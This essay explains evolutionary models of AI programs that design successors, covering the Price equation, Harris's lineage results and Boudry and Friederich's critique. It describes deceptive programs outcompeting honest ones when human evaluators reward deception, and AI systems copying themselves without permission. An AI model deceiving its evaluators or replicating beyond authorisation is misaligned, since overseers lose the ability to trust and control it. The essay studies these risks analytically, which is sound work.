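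The Price equation also applies to AI programs that design their successors. Without mutation, it implies that average fitness can never fall, since it rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. But the changes in AI redesign are frequent and large, so the transmission term, which measures how offspring differ from their parents, can outweigh selection. The equation therefore allows each program to design a slightly worse one until fitness reaches zero.

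The growth rate of a program's whole line of descent, which Harris calls its lineage exponent, determines its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has doubled and B's has grown about 58-fold.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes copies of itself. Like retention in human culture, locked copies keep a good design from disappearing when its successors turn out worse.

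A program can be fit without being useful, however. Harris shows that selection will maximise both deception and real ability if human evaluators give more computing power to programs that deceive them, and deception neither helps nor hinders ability. Suppose deceptive programs start as 1% of the population and get 10% more computing power than equally able honest ones. They become the majority after 49 generations. That takes seven weeks if programs copy themselves daily, but 16 years if a generation is a new commercial model every four months, and evaluators would probably notice and adapt during those years.

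Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs could still learn to cheat the tests. The model leaves out merged code, communication between AIs, and any response by AIs or humans to each other's behaviour.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are more sceptical about selection of this kind. In *The Selfish Machine*, they point out that selection works best on separate lines of descent that change in small steps. AI developers constantly borrow from one another and often redesign whole systems, which mixes the lines and weakens selection. They also note that market competition has not made aircraft more dangerous, because passengers and regulators demand safety, though they accept that AI is harder to understand than aircraft and has far more uses.

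Borrowing across lines of descent may weaken natural selection, but it is also a large part of why human culture changes so fast. A population of AI systems that exchanged everything they learned would be less Darwinian and might well improve more quickly.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI might hide selfish motives from the people selecting it. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that a Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers acting against it. Harris's result partly answers them, because deception can spread when evaluators reward it, whether or not the program is selfish. But Harris assumes that evaluators never learn, so the result doesn't show that deception would spread if developers acted against it.

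Both works treat control over copying as decisive. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI weapons. If systems copied themselves without permission, selection would favour a tendency to keep copying for its own sake. Even then, Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would dominate for long, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors. Their goals would then matter more than anything selection had favoured.
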